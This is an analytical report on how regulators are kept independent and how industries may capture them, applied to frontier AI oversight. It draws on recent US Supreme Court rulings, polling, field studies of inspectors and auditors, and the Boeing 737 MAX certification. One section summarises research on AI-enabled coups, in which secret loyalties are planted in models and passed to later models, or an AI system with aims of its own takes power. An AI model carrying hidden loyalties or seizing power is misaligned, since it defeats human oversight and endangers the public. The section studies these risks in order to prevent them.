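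The majority's accountability argument is strongest when a decision is visible and voters care about it. It is weaker for a quiet decision to waive one company's test, because few voters will hear of it and fewer will rank it above the economy. Voters also cannot vote out a president in a final term. But the ruling rests on the majority's reading of the Constitution and its history, so evidence that independent agencies regulate better would not have changed the result.

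Gorsuch joined the majority but found the consequences troubling. Congress had given these agencies power to make laws and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and the president now controls all of it. Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given the agencies so much power had it known this would happen, and he wants the Court to return the lawmaking power to Congress and the judging power to the courts.

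The ruling probably applies far beyond the FTC. Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had already faced political pressure. The Court did not decide how far presidents may dismiss more junior officials. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Court was possibly giving the president more power over ordinary federal workers, though other precedents protect them. For AI, that could matter as much as the power to fire agency heads, because the people who test AI models are mostly civil servants. The ruling changed little for the leadership of CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, because the White House already controlled it.

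### The Federal Reserve and what remains for Congress

On the same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court held five to four that the Constitution allows Congress to protect the governors from removal, and that Cook was entitled to see the evidence and respond before any dismissal. It did not decide whether the president could eventually remove her.

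Roberts wrote this opinion too, and much of it reads like Majone. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. To restore confidence, Roberts wrote, Congress had to "tie its own hands" and place the power to create money elsewhere. The opinion also explains well how weak protection from dismissal fails. If any past misstep could justify dismissal, a governor would think about that before speaking or voting.

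The same could be said of an official deciding whether a powerful company may release a model. But the Court also relied on history. Early Congresses had created two national banks that presidents did not control, and the majority treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the case as the only exception so far, and suggests that the Court might look for founding-era precedents when judging other agencies. An AI regulator would struggle to find such a precedent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

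The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes other tools that Congress still has. Congress could take powers back from an agency, or require a minimum number of commissioners to take part before the agency can act. It could also require more than a bare majority for a decision, so that at least one commissioner from the minority party would have to agree. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Quorum and supermajority rules make an agency harder to abuse by making it harder for the agency to do anything, so a president who wanted no AI regulation could fire a few commissioners and leave the rest unable to act.

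The *Slaughter* opinion may also leave room for Congress to create an independent office that studies frontier models. Roberts wrote that Congress can set up independent bodies to assist with its own work, and he pointed to an earlier case that separates gathering information from enforcing the law. Such an office might have honest aims and real expertise, but it could only report its findings to Congress, not license a model or fine a company.

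### Who decides what the law means

Judges have also taken more control of what agencies may do. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, even if the judges preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still learn from an agency's expertise, but they must decide for themselves what the law means, a rule the Court repeated in *Cook*.

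Suppose an AI law covers any developer who "substantially modifies" a frontier model, and a small company retrains one on its own data. The agency decides that this counts as a substantial modification. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have upheld that decision. Now the company can ask a judge to interpret the phrase independently, and the judge may know nothing about how retraining changes a model.

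The decision protects companies and the public from an agency that stretches its powers or changes its reading of the law with every election. It also gives well-funded companies more to gain from suing, and ties the agency to words Congress chose before the technology changed. Congress can soften the effect by explicitly letting the agency define a term, in which case judges will mostly check that it stayed within the limits Congress set. Together with *Slaughter*, the decision leaves less for experts to settle, because the president can dismiss the head of their agency and a judge can reject their interpretation of the law.

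### Oversight as a route to power

A president who abuses an agency today needs many people to cooperate. Officials have to sign the orders, and soldiers or police may have to enforce them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning strategy, designing weapons and breaking into computers.

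In one scenario, a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader. In another, someone inside a developer builds secret loyalties into a model, which passes them on to the later models it helps design, and eventually the army uses models with those loyalties. The danger most relevant to regulation is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could claim that, for security reasons, nobody else should use the most capable systems, and then use those systems to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

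An AI agency could make that easier. It might see every frontier model before the public does and be able to block its release. If the agency's head serves at the president's pleasure, a small group in the White House could in effect decide who has the strongest models, and keep one for itself. Merging all frontier development into a single government project would concentrate power further, and Davidson and colleagues advise against it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

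They still want more government oversight. They argue that company leaders could seize power too, and are the most likely people to plant secret loyalties, so leaving developers alone would only change who poses the danger. They want both the executive and the legislature to build the expertise to check on developers, and several independent groups to share access to the best models. They also want rules against using government AI for partisan ends, and against letting one person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

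Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but answer that some, such as technically enforced limits on what a model will do, are hard for one person to undo. They add that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try. But they wrote before *Slaughter*, and a safeguard that depends on an agency head being willing to say no is weaker now that the president can replace that person.

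No past case tests this argument about what AI could make possible. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, and the scenario of a loyal AI workforce requires governments to hand over most of their soldiers' and officials' work to AI. But even a small probability of a takeover matters when the result might be permanent. One reader, replying to the online post *AI-enabled coups*, adds that someone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it while few people could keep it in check, and that a system with aims of its own could then take power for itself.

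### One country's voters

Even an American agency that answers fully to American voters does not answer to people abroad. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost Americans $5 billion and nobody else anything, and would prevent an expected $50 billion of harm spread evenly over everyone on Earth. The American share of the benefit would be $2 billion. An agency that counted only American gains and losses would reject the extra testing, although the world would gain an expected $45 billion net. Making the agency more accountable to American voters would not help unless those voters cared about people abroad.

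Many voters care, but competition between countries makes it harder for them to support restraint. A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Newsweek reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said he would be open to a pause in advanced AI development if it were verifiable and "truly global", with China included, but considers this unlikely. Voters in each country could prefer that everyone slow down and still punish their own government for slowing down first.

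Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a test that does not depend on the right to vote. The test is whether people affected by a decision can challenge it, have it reviewed and get it overridden. Foreign users of Anthropic's models had no obvious way to do any of this when the US government restricted their access in June 2026. National governments could give foreigners some of these rights. US agencies that follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure already accept comments from abroad, although officials don't have to give foreigners' views as much weight as voters' views. Treaties can do more, because each government can agree to limit its own actions in exchange for others doing the same. People not yet born can't take part in any of these processes.

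### What surveys find

Present voters can at least express their preferences, and in polls, most Americans favor AI safety rules. A Quinnipiac University poll reported by Newsweek found that 91 percent of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules.

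These are large majorities, but they support a vague idea. "Guardrails" could mean a licensing agency, a right to sue or a warning label. Gallup mentioned slower development in its question, but not higher prices or a president with the power to block a model. Support for a particular agency might be much lower.

Far fewer people trust those who would write or follow the rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in 2025. About 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent felt the same about companies developing and using AI responsibly. Even so, 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried that it would go too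 far.

People can consistently want regulation from a government they distrust. Some may expect an agency to do a mediocre job and still prefer it to leaving the companies alone. Others may be thinking of the regulator they would like when they ask for regulation, and of the one they expect when they answer the question about confidence.

People's trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively varies widely. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 89 percent of Indians had this trust, but only 22 percent of Greeks did. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44 percent trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent not. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. If American decisions about frontier models affect everyone, most of the people affected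 live in countries with limited trust in the United States.

The fourfold gap in trust between India and Greece probably reflects what people think of their government in general rather than how trustworthy its regulators are, since few people anywhere have dealt with an AI regulator. Party loyalty also affects the answers. In the same survey, with a Republican in the White House, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Very few people in either group could have known how the government tested AI models.

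## Field experiments and statistical studies of regulators

The public rarely sees how a regulator treats the companies it oversees. Researchers can sometimes find out by comparing companies an agency inspected with similar ones it didn't, or by comparing two officials who judged the same company. These comparisons can show fairly well whether an agency's work does any good, but it is much harder to show that an industry has captured the agency.

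### What it takes to show capture

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who questioned Stigler's reading of the truck data, has proposed a standard of proof for capture. A researcher needs a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy shifted away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and evidence that the industry acted to bring about the shift and caused much of it.

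If a city started letting restaurants keep chicken at 8 degrees Celsius instead of 5, a researcher trying to prove regulatory capture would have to show that the warmer chicken made enough people ill to outweigh the savings on electricity. The researcher would also have to show that the city would otherwise have kept the stricter limit, and that restaurant owners, rather than, say, a report from the city's own scientists, persuaded officials to relax it.

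Most claims of capture rest on weaker evidence than this. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and the Harvard Business School professor David Moss (2013) argue that generations of scholars have found correlations between agencies' decisions and an industry's wishes, but that few have ruled out other explanations, such as the industry and the public wanting the same thing. In a famous 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to take the railroads' view of things as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter as evidence of capture ever since, and it inspired Bernstein's account of how agencies age. But it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*.

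Since people disagree about the public interest, Carpenter suggests in an essay for ProMarket that researchers could judge agencies against the goals Congress has written into law. This standard is easier to apply, but an industry may have helped write the law, as Stigler expected. It also doesn't help much with frontier AI in the United States, because Congress has not yet given an agency a goal for regulating it.

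Proving that an industry caused the shift is even harder. Carpenter and Moss define strong capture as happening "by the intent and action of the industry itself". *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of their book, describes this as a high barrier. The definition seems to exclude much of what Kwak called cultural capture, which can happen without any plan by the industry. Researchers who apply the standard strictly will therefore miss some real influence, but if they relax it, they will find capture almost everywhere.

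Asking the people involved doesn't settle whether an agency has been captured. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, asked interest groups about 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, giving them all the same definition of capture. Groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether it was captured, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to think it was.

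### Random workplace inspections

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others. Their injuries also tend to fall afterward, even if the inspector did nothing useful, because a more ordinary year usually follows an especially bad one.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own safety logs, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs. Injuries can then appear to rise after an inspection when the company is only recording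 more of them.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries a year and 26 percent lower injury costs than the comparison firms. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Levine estimated very roughly that one inspection saves $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings.

The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt the firms, though their evidence is stronger for jobs than for sales. They estimated that employment rose by 2.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 0.5 percent fall to a 5.8 percent rise, so large job losses are unlikely. The interval for sales ran from an 8.4 percent fall to an 8.8 percent rise, so the study cannot rule out a loss that would matter a great deal to a firm's owner.

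Levine described the study as a randomized controlled trial, but a review by the US Department of Labor classed it as nonexperimental and rated its evidence "moderate". Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from, so they had to choose comparison firms themselves by matching on industry, region and size. Cal/OSHA may have randomly selected some of those firms too but not inspected them, since inspectors had some discretion. The reviewers were still fairly confident in the result because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

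A later study makes the result more believable. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, also allocated some of its inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each of these inspections led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent drop. It also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspectors by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to visit.

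These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety inspection is only for show. They also suggest that the rules being enforced are not mostly useless, because enforcing useless rules would cost firms money without protecting anyone. But comparing inspected and uninspected firms can't show whether the rules should have been stricter, or whether industry lobbying had kept the number of inspectors low. It also doesn't capture safety improvements that firms made merely because an inspector might come.

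### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports illegal pollution may lose the client, and one known for leniency can expect more business.

The state regulator could revoke dishonest auditors' certificates, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

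In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test different auditing rules in a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half of the plants at random to the new rules for two years. The researchers chose each of these plants' auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

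The engineers also checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Soot and dust from boilers gave the clearest picture of what had been going on:

| Boiler soot and dust, plants under the old rules | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

The auditors had reported most plants' pollution as just under the legal limit, where a reading would attract little attention. Some plants were much cleaner than reported, which suggests that their auditors had made up a safe number instead of measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal, and the new rules cut this by about 80 percent.

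Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The change therefore can't be due entirely to honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The factories had reason to worry about accurate reports because the regulator punished serious violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. If it had been unable or unwilling to do this, better audits might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

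Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so it isn't possible to tell from the experiment which part mattered most. They found some nonexperimental evidence that the bonuses for accuracy helped. They also argue that each part depends on the others, since a factory could still bribe an auditor whom nobody checks, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Some proposals for AI would have the government assign evaluators to developers. A government that copied only the assignment would be relying on a change that wasn't tested separately in the experiment.

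The results also call for caution because the experiment lasted two years in one state, and about 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit in a given year under either set of rules. The experiment found corruption in the information that reached the regulator, but it did not show that industry had captured the regulator itself. Duflo and colleagues rejected the possibility that the regulator had set its limits so that plants could just meet them, because the engineers' readings did not bunch below the limit.

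### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks can choose a state or national charter, and the choice affects who supervises them. If state-supervised banks look riskier, this could be because state supervisors are lenient or because risky banks choose state charters.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) got around this problem using a 1994 law. Under the law, many state-chartered banks began to alternate between state and federal examiners, with exams usually 12 or 18 months apart. Which examiner came next did not depend on the bank's health. Both examiners used the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious trouble, and the study followed the ratings from 1996 to 2010.

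Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners. They made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made more of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and recovered somewhat after a state one. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision, and some began adjusting their books about six months before the federal examiners came.

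A tougher examiner is not necessarily a better one. Agarwal and colleagues argue that state regulators were too lenient, because states with larger gaps between state and federal ratings had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government's bailout money. Individual banks with a large gap in the past were also more likely to become "problem banks" later. But lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random, and a weak local economy could cause both leniency and bank failures. Also, a problem bank is defined as one with a rating of 4 or 5, so this measure depends partly on the judgment of examiners, which the researchers were trying to evaluate.

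The state supervisors' association objected strongly to an early draft (CSBS 2012). It wrote that the researchers were wrong to treat the ratings as independent, because state and federal examiners coordinate their work and often attend each other's examinations. This is a fair criticism of the method, but coordination would tend to make the ratings more alike, so it doesn't explain why they differed. The association was more persuasive in rejecting the assumption that a harsher rating must be correct. A local examiner may know that a bank's borrowers will recover after a factory reopens, and a downgrade could make the bank's position worse.

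The association also took offence at the draft's conclusion that banks had captured their state supervisors. The later versions don't support that conclusion. State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and where their agencies were short of money and trained staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. In the published version, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) wrote that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, which they had stated as fact a year earlier.

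By Carpenter's standard, this is good evidence that policy differed but poor evidence of capture. Protecting local jobs in a recession is arguably in the public interest, and nobody showed that the banks did anything to cause the leniency. The leniency could still be bad policy, especially when people elsewhere pay for bank failures through the national deposit insurance fund.

### The revolving door

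The hope of a job in industry can make an official more lenient or tougher, depending on what the future employer wants. Laffont and Tirole treated it as a reason for leniency. But companies and law firms need skilled people, and an official can show skill by winning difficult cases. A reputation for tough enforcement also makes clients more willing to pay for a former enforcer's advice.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners who left to work for firms that file patent applications. These examiners had granted more patents to the firms that later hired them than to others, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

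In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and co-authors followed the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Enforcement was generally tougher when the lawyers later joined private firms that defend clients against the commission. For example, these lawyers recovered a larger share of investors' losses and were more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant.

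The nature of the work probably explains much of the difference. A patent examiner decides many applications with little publicity. A firm that files many of them benefits from each one granted and has little reason to admire an examiner for refusing them. Securities lawyers face opponents in public cases that can last for years, and a law firm that has lost to one of them has seen that lawyer's ability firsthand. The firm also loses little from the defeat, because its client paid the penalty.

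Neither study assigned job offers at random. A firm might hire the examiners who already shared its generous view of what deserves a patent, and the best securities lawyers might win more cases and get better offers even if they weren't hoping for a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann's finding about firms that never hired the examiner makes the first explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out.

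An official who tests AI models could have an incentive to impress developers or to please them. Finding a dangerous flaw that a developer's own staff had missed would be an excellent way to show skill to a future employer. An official who decides in private whether to waive a test is closer to the patent examiner, and may be tempted to please the developer. A ban on later jobs in industry would remove both incentives, but it could also make it harder to hire skilled people.

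### Whose comments change the rules

Most American agencies publish a draft of a rule and invite comments from anyone, which they have to consider before issuing the final version. Because drafts, comments and final rules are usually public, researchers can check who asked for a change and whether the agency made it.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 for *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They found agencies changed their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do the same for other interest groups.

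A more recent study by Love covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments on AI policy, describes the results. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text of the rule unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to protect themselves in court, where a judge may ask whether they took an objection seriously.

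Both findings could be true. Love measured how often agencies change a draft after citing a comment, while Yackee and Yackee asked which side the changes favor. If businesses make 90 requests and an agency grants 30, while citizens' groups make 10 and it grants two, the agency has rejected 68 percent of all requests. But businesses have won 30 of the 32 changes, and their success rate is higher, at 33 percent against 20. A citation without a change also isn't always a defeat, because some commenters write to support the draft as it stands.

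Even a strong pattern in favour of business would not meet Carpenter's standard, because some of the changes may be technical corrections that serve the public. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who particularly valued comments with data and technical recommendations. To separate corrections from favours, a researcher would have to judge each change on its merits, which takes much longer than counting changes.

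Counting public comments also misses any influence on the agency before it published its draft. If an industry privately persuaded officials to leave out a requirement, it may have no changes left to request, and the agency's record will show no sign of the industry's influence.

### From frequent harms to rare disasters

Most of these studies were possible because the regulator makes many similar decisions and the results appear quickly. Injuries happen every year, chimneys emit smoke every day, and patent examiners decide huge numbers of applications. But the frontier AI disasters that people worry about most might happen once or never.

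If each firm in the California study had a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, and an inspection halved that chance, the 409 uninspected firms would have about two catastrophes on average over five years and the 409 inspected firms about one. By luck alone, the inspected group would have at least as many catastrophes as the uninspected group about four times in ten, so a very valuable programme could easily look useless. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a study of this kind would have almost no chance of detecting a similar benefit from inspecting them.

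When disasters are too rare to study, researchers can measure a more common event that seems related, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they used problem banks in place of actual bank failures. This works only if the common event and the rare one have the same causes. Guard rails and gloves can prevent many cuts and falls in a factory without making an explosion any less likely. An AI agency could likewise become good at reducing everyday misuse and still miss a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

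The 2008 financial crisis gives reason not to generalize from the rotation study to the largest banks. Most banks in the study were small, and the very largest were outside the rotation. CSBS complained that federal supervisors, the tougher ones in the study, had never taken formal enforcement action against the largest banks that taxpayers later rescued, and had not even classed them as problem banks. CSBS had an obvious interest in criticising its federal counterparts, but the study does not contradict its complaint, since supervisors can be strict with hundreds of community banks and still hesitate to confront a very large one.

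The lesson from Gujarat about who pays the auditor applies better to AI, because an evaluator who needs a developer's next contract has a reason to please the developer, however rare the danger is. The bonus for accuracy is harder to copy, because engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance that a model will cause a disaster at one in 100 and another puts it at one in 10,000. Under either estimate, the most likely result is no disaster, so a government would have to wait a very long time to learn which evaluator deserved the bonus.

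## Aviation: a strong safety record and the Boeing 737 MAX

When disasters are too rare to study statistically, researchers can reconstruct how a single one happened. Investigators read internal emails, interview engineers and can often establish who knew what on which day. A case history like this can show how, for example, an engineer's warning failed to reach a regulator, but not how often such failures happen.

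Case histories also mislead because people choose them for their disasters. Suppose an agency lets companies check nine-tenths of their products themselves, and investigators study ten that failed. Even if self-checking makes failure no more likely, they will probably find that the companies checked about nine of the ten, the same share as among products that never failed. Investigators who know the outcome will also pick out the email that predicted it, while nobody looks for equally worried emails about parts that worked. And case histories seldom cover dangerous designs that a regulator refused.

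Aviation is a useful case partly because the agency that approved the Boeing 737 MAX also oversees one of the safest forms of transport.

### The fall in airline deaths

MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) describes research by Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor, and a co-author on the risk of death each time a passenger boards a commercial flight anywhere in the world. With the figures that MIT News gives for the decades in between, the risk has fallen about 39-fold:

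| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

At the latest rate, someone who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 37,500 years before dying in a crash. The number of fatal accidents varies a lot from year to year. The International Air Transport Association counted one in 2023 and seven in 2024, when there were about 40 million flights.

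The risk was lowest in 2018–2022, the period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, so a good overall record can obscure a serious failure. US airline statistics, which show one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, exclude the MAX deaths because the victims were flying with Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, even though an American agency had approved the plane.

### How aviation learns from its mistakes

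Before an American manufacturer can sell a new airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve its design, a step called type certification. To get approval, the manufacturer must show the FAA that the design meets the rules. Once the plane is flying, manufacturers and airlines must report certain faults, such as an engine fire, and the FAA can order every operator of that model to make a repair.

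Many near misses cause no damage, so only the crew knows about them. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its pilots misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. They may be franker with NASA than with the FAA, which can suspend their licences. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

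A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It does not make rules or certify planes, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. After a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, the NTSB found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. But the NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA can decline them. The NTSB is also not necessarily independent of the president, who dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

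### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with an FAA contact. Under a system the FAA created in 2005, Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 "authorized representatives", who judged on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs met the rules. Boeing also paid them, as the factories in Gujarat paid their auditors. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure".

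The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 employees, about half of them engineers.

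In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, so the rise to 79 tasks may be less extraordinary than it looks. The two counts might not measure quite the same thing, and an international panel of aviation authorities thought that the FAA had given Boeing some unusual powers. Still, heavy delegation alone can't explain why the MAX crashed and other planes didn't. The House committee examined only Boeing's programme, so it could not compare Boeing with other manufacturers. Which tasks the FAA delegated probably mattered more. It at first kept the safety documents for new flight-control software, but later delegated those to Boeing too.

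### The software the FAA didn't understand

That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. In 2011, facing competition from a more efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, instead of developing a new plane. The 737 sits so close to the ground that Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward. This changed how the plane handled when its nose was high and raised the risk of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. When a sensor showed the plane meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down.

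In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating when it shouldn't, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing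 system, and an authorized representative approved the plan.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speeds, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The FAA granted the request, and the officials responsible did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. MCAS also relied on only one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later told the committee he hadn't known this.

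That June, after a test flight, an authorized representative raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues at Boeing discounted the concerns, and the FAA never heard about them.

Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system's existence. But the FAA did not know how powerful MCAS had become or how badly a pilot had coped with it in the simulator. No rule required Boeing to disclose the simulator result.

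### Two crashes

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention this in his maintenance log entry. As in Virginia in 1974, the next crew didn't know that an earlier crew had survived the same danger. They took off in the same plane the next day, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

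The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later, after deleting a reference to MCAS from a draft. In December its staff estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them.

A few months' delay can look tolerable when a risk is spread over decades. If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would average one every two years, and the chance of at least one in any five months would be about one in five. The chance would be much lower early on, before Boeing had delivered most of the planes. This may help explain the FAA's decision, but passengers never got to decide whether to accept the risk.

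On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff. A false sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

### Capture or a lack of expertise

The House committee, led by Democrats, blamed "regulatory capture", and some of its evidence supports this. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and the unhappiest may have been the most likely to respond. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman,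 also found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

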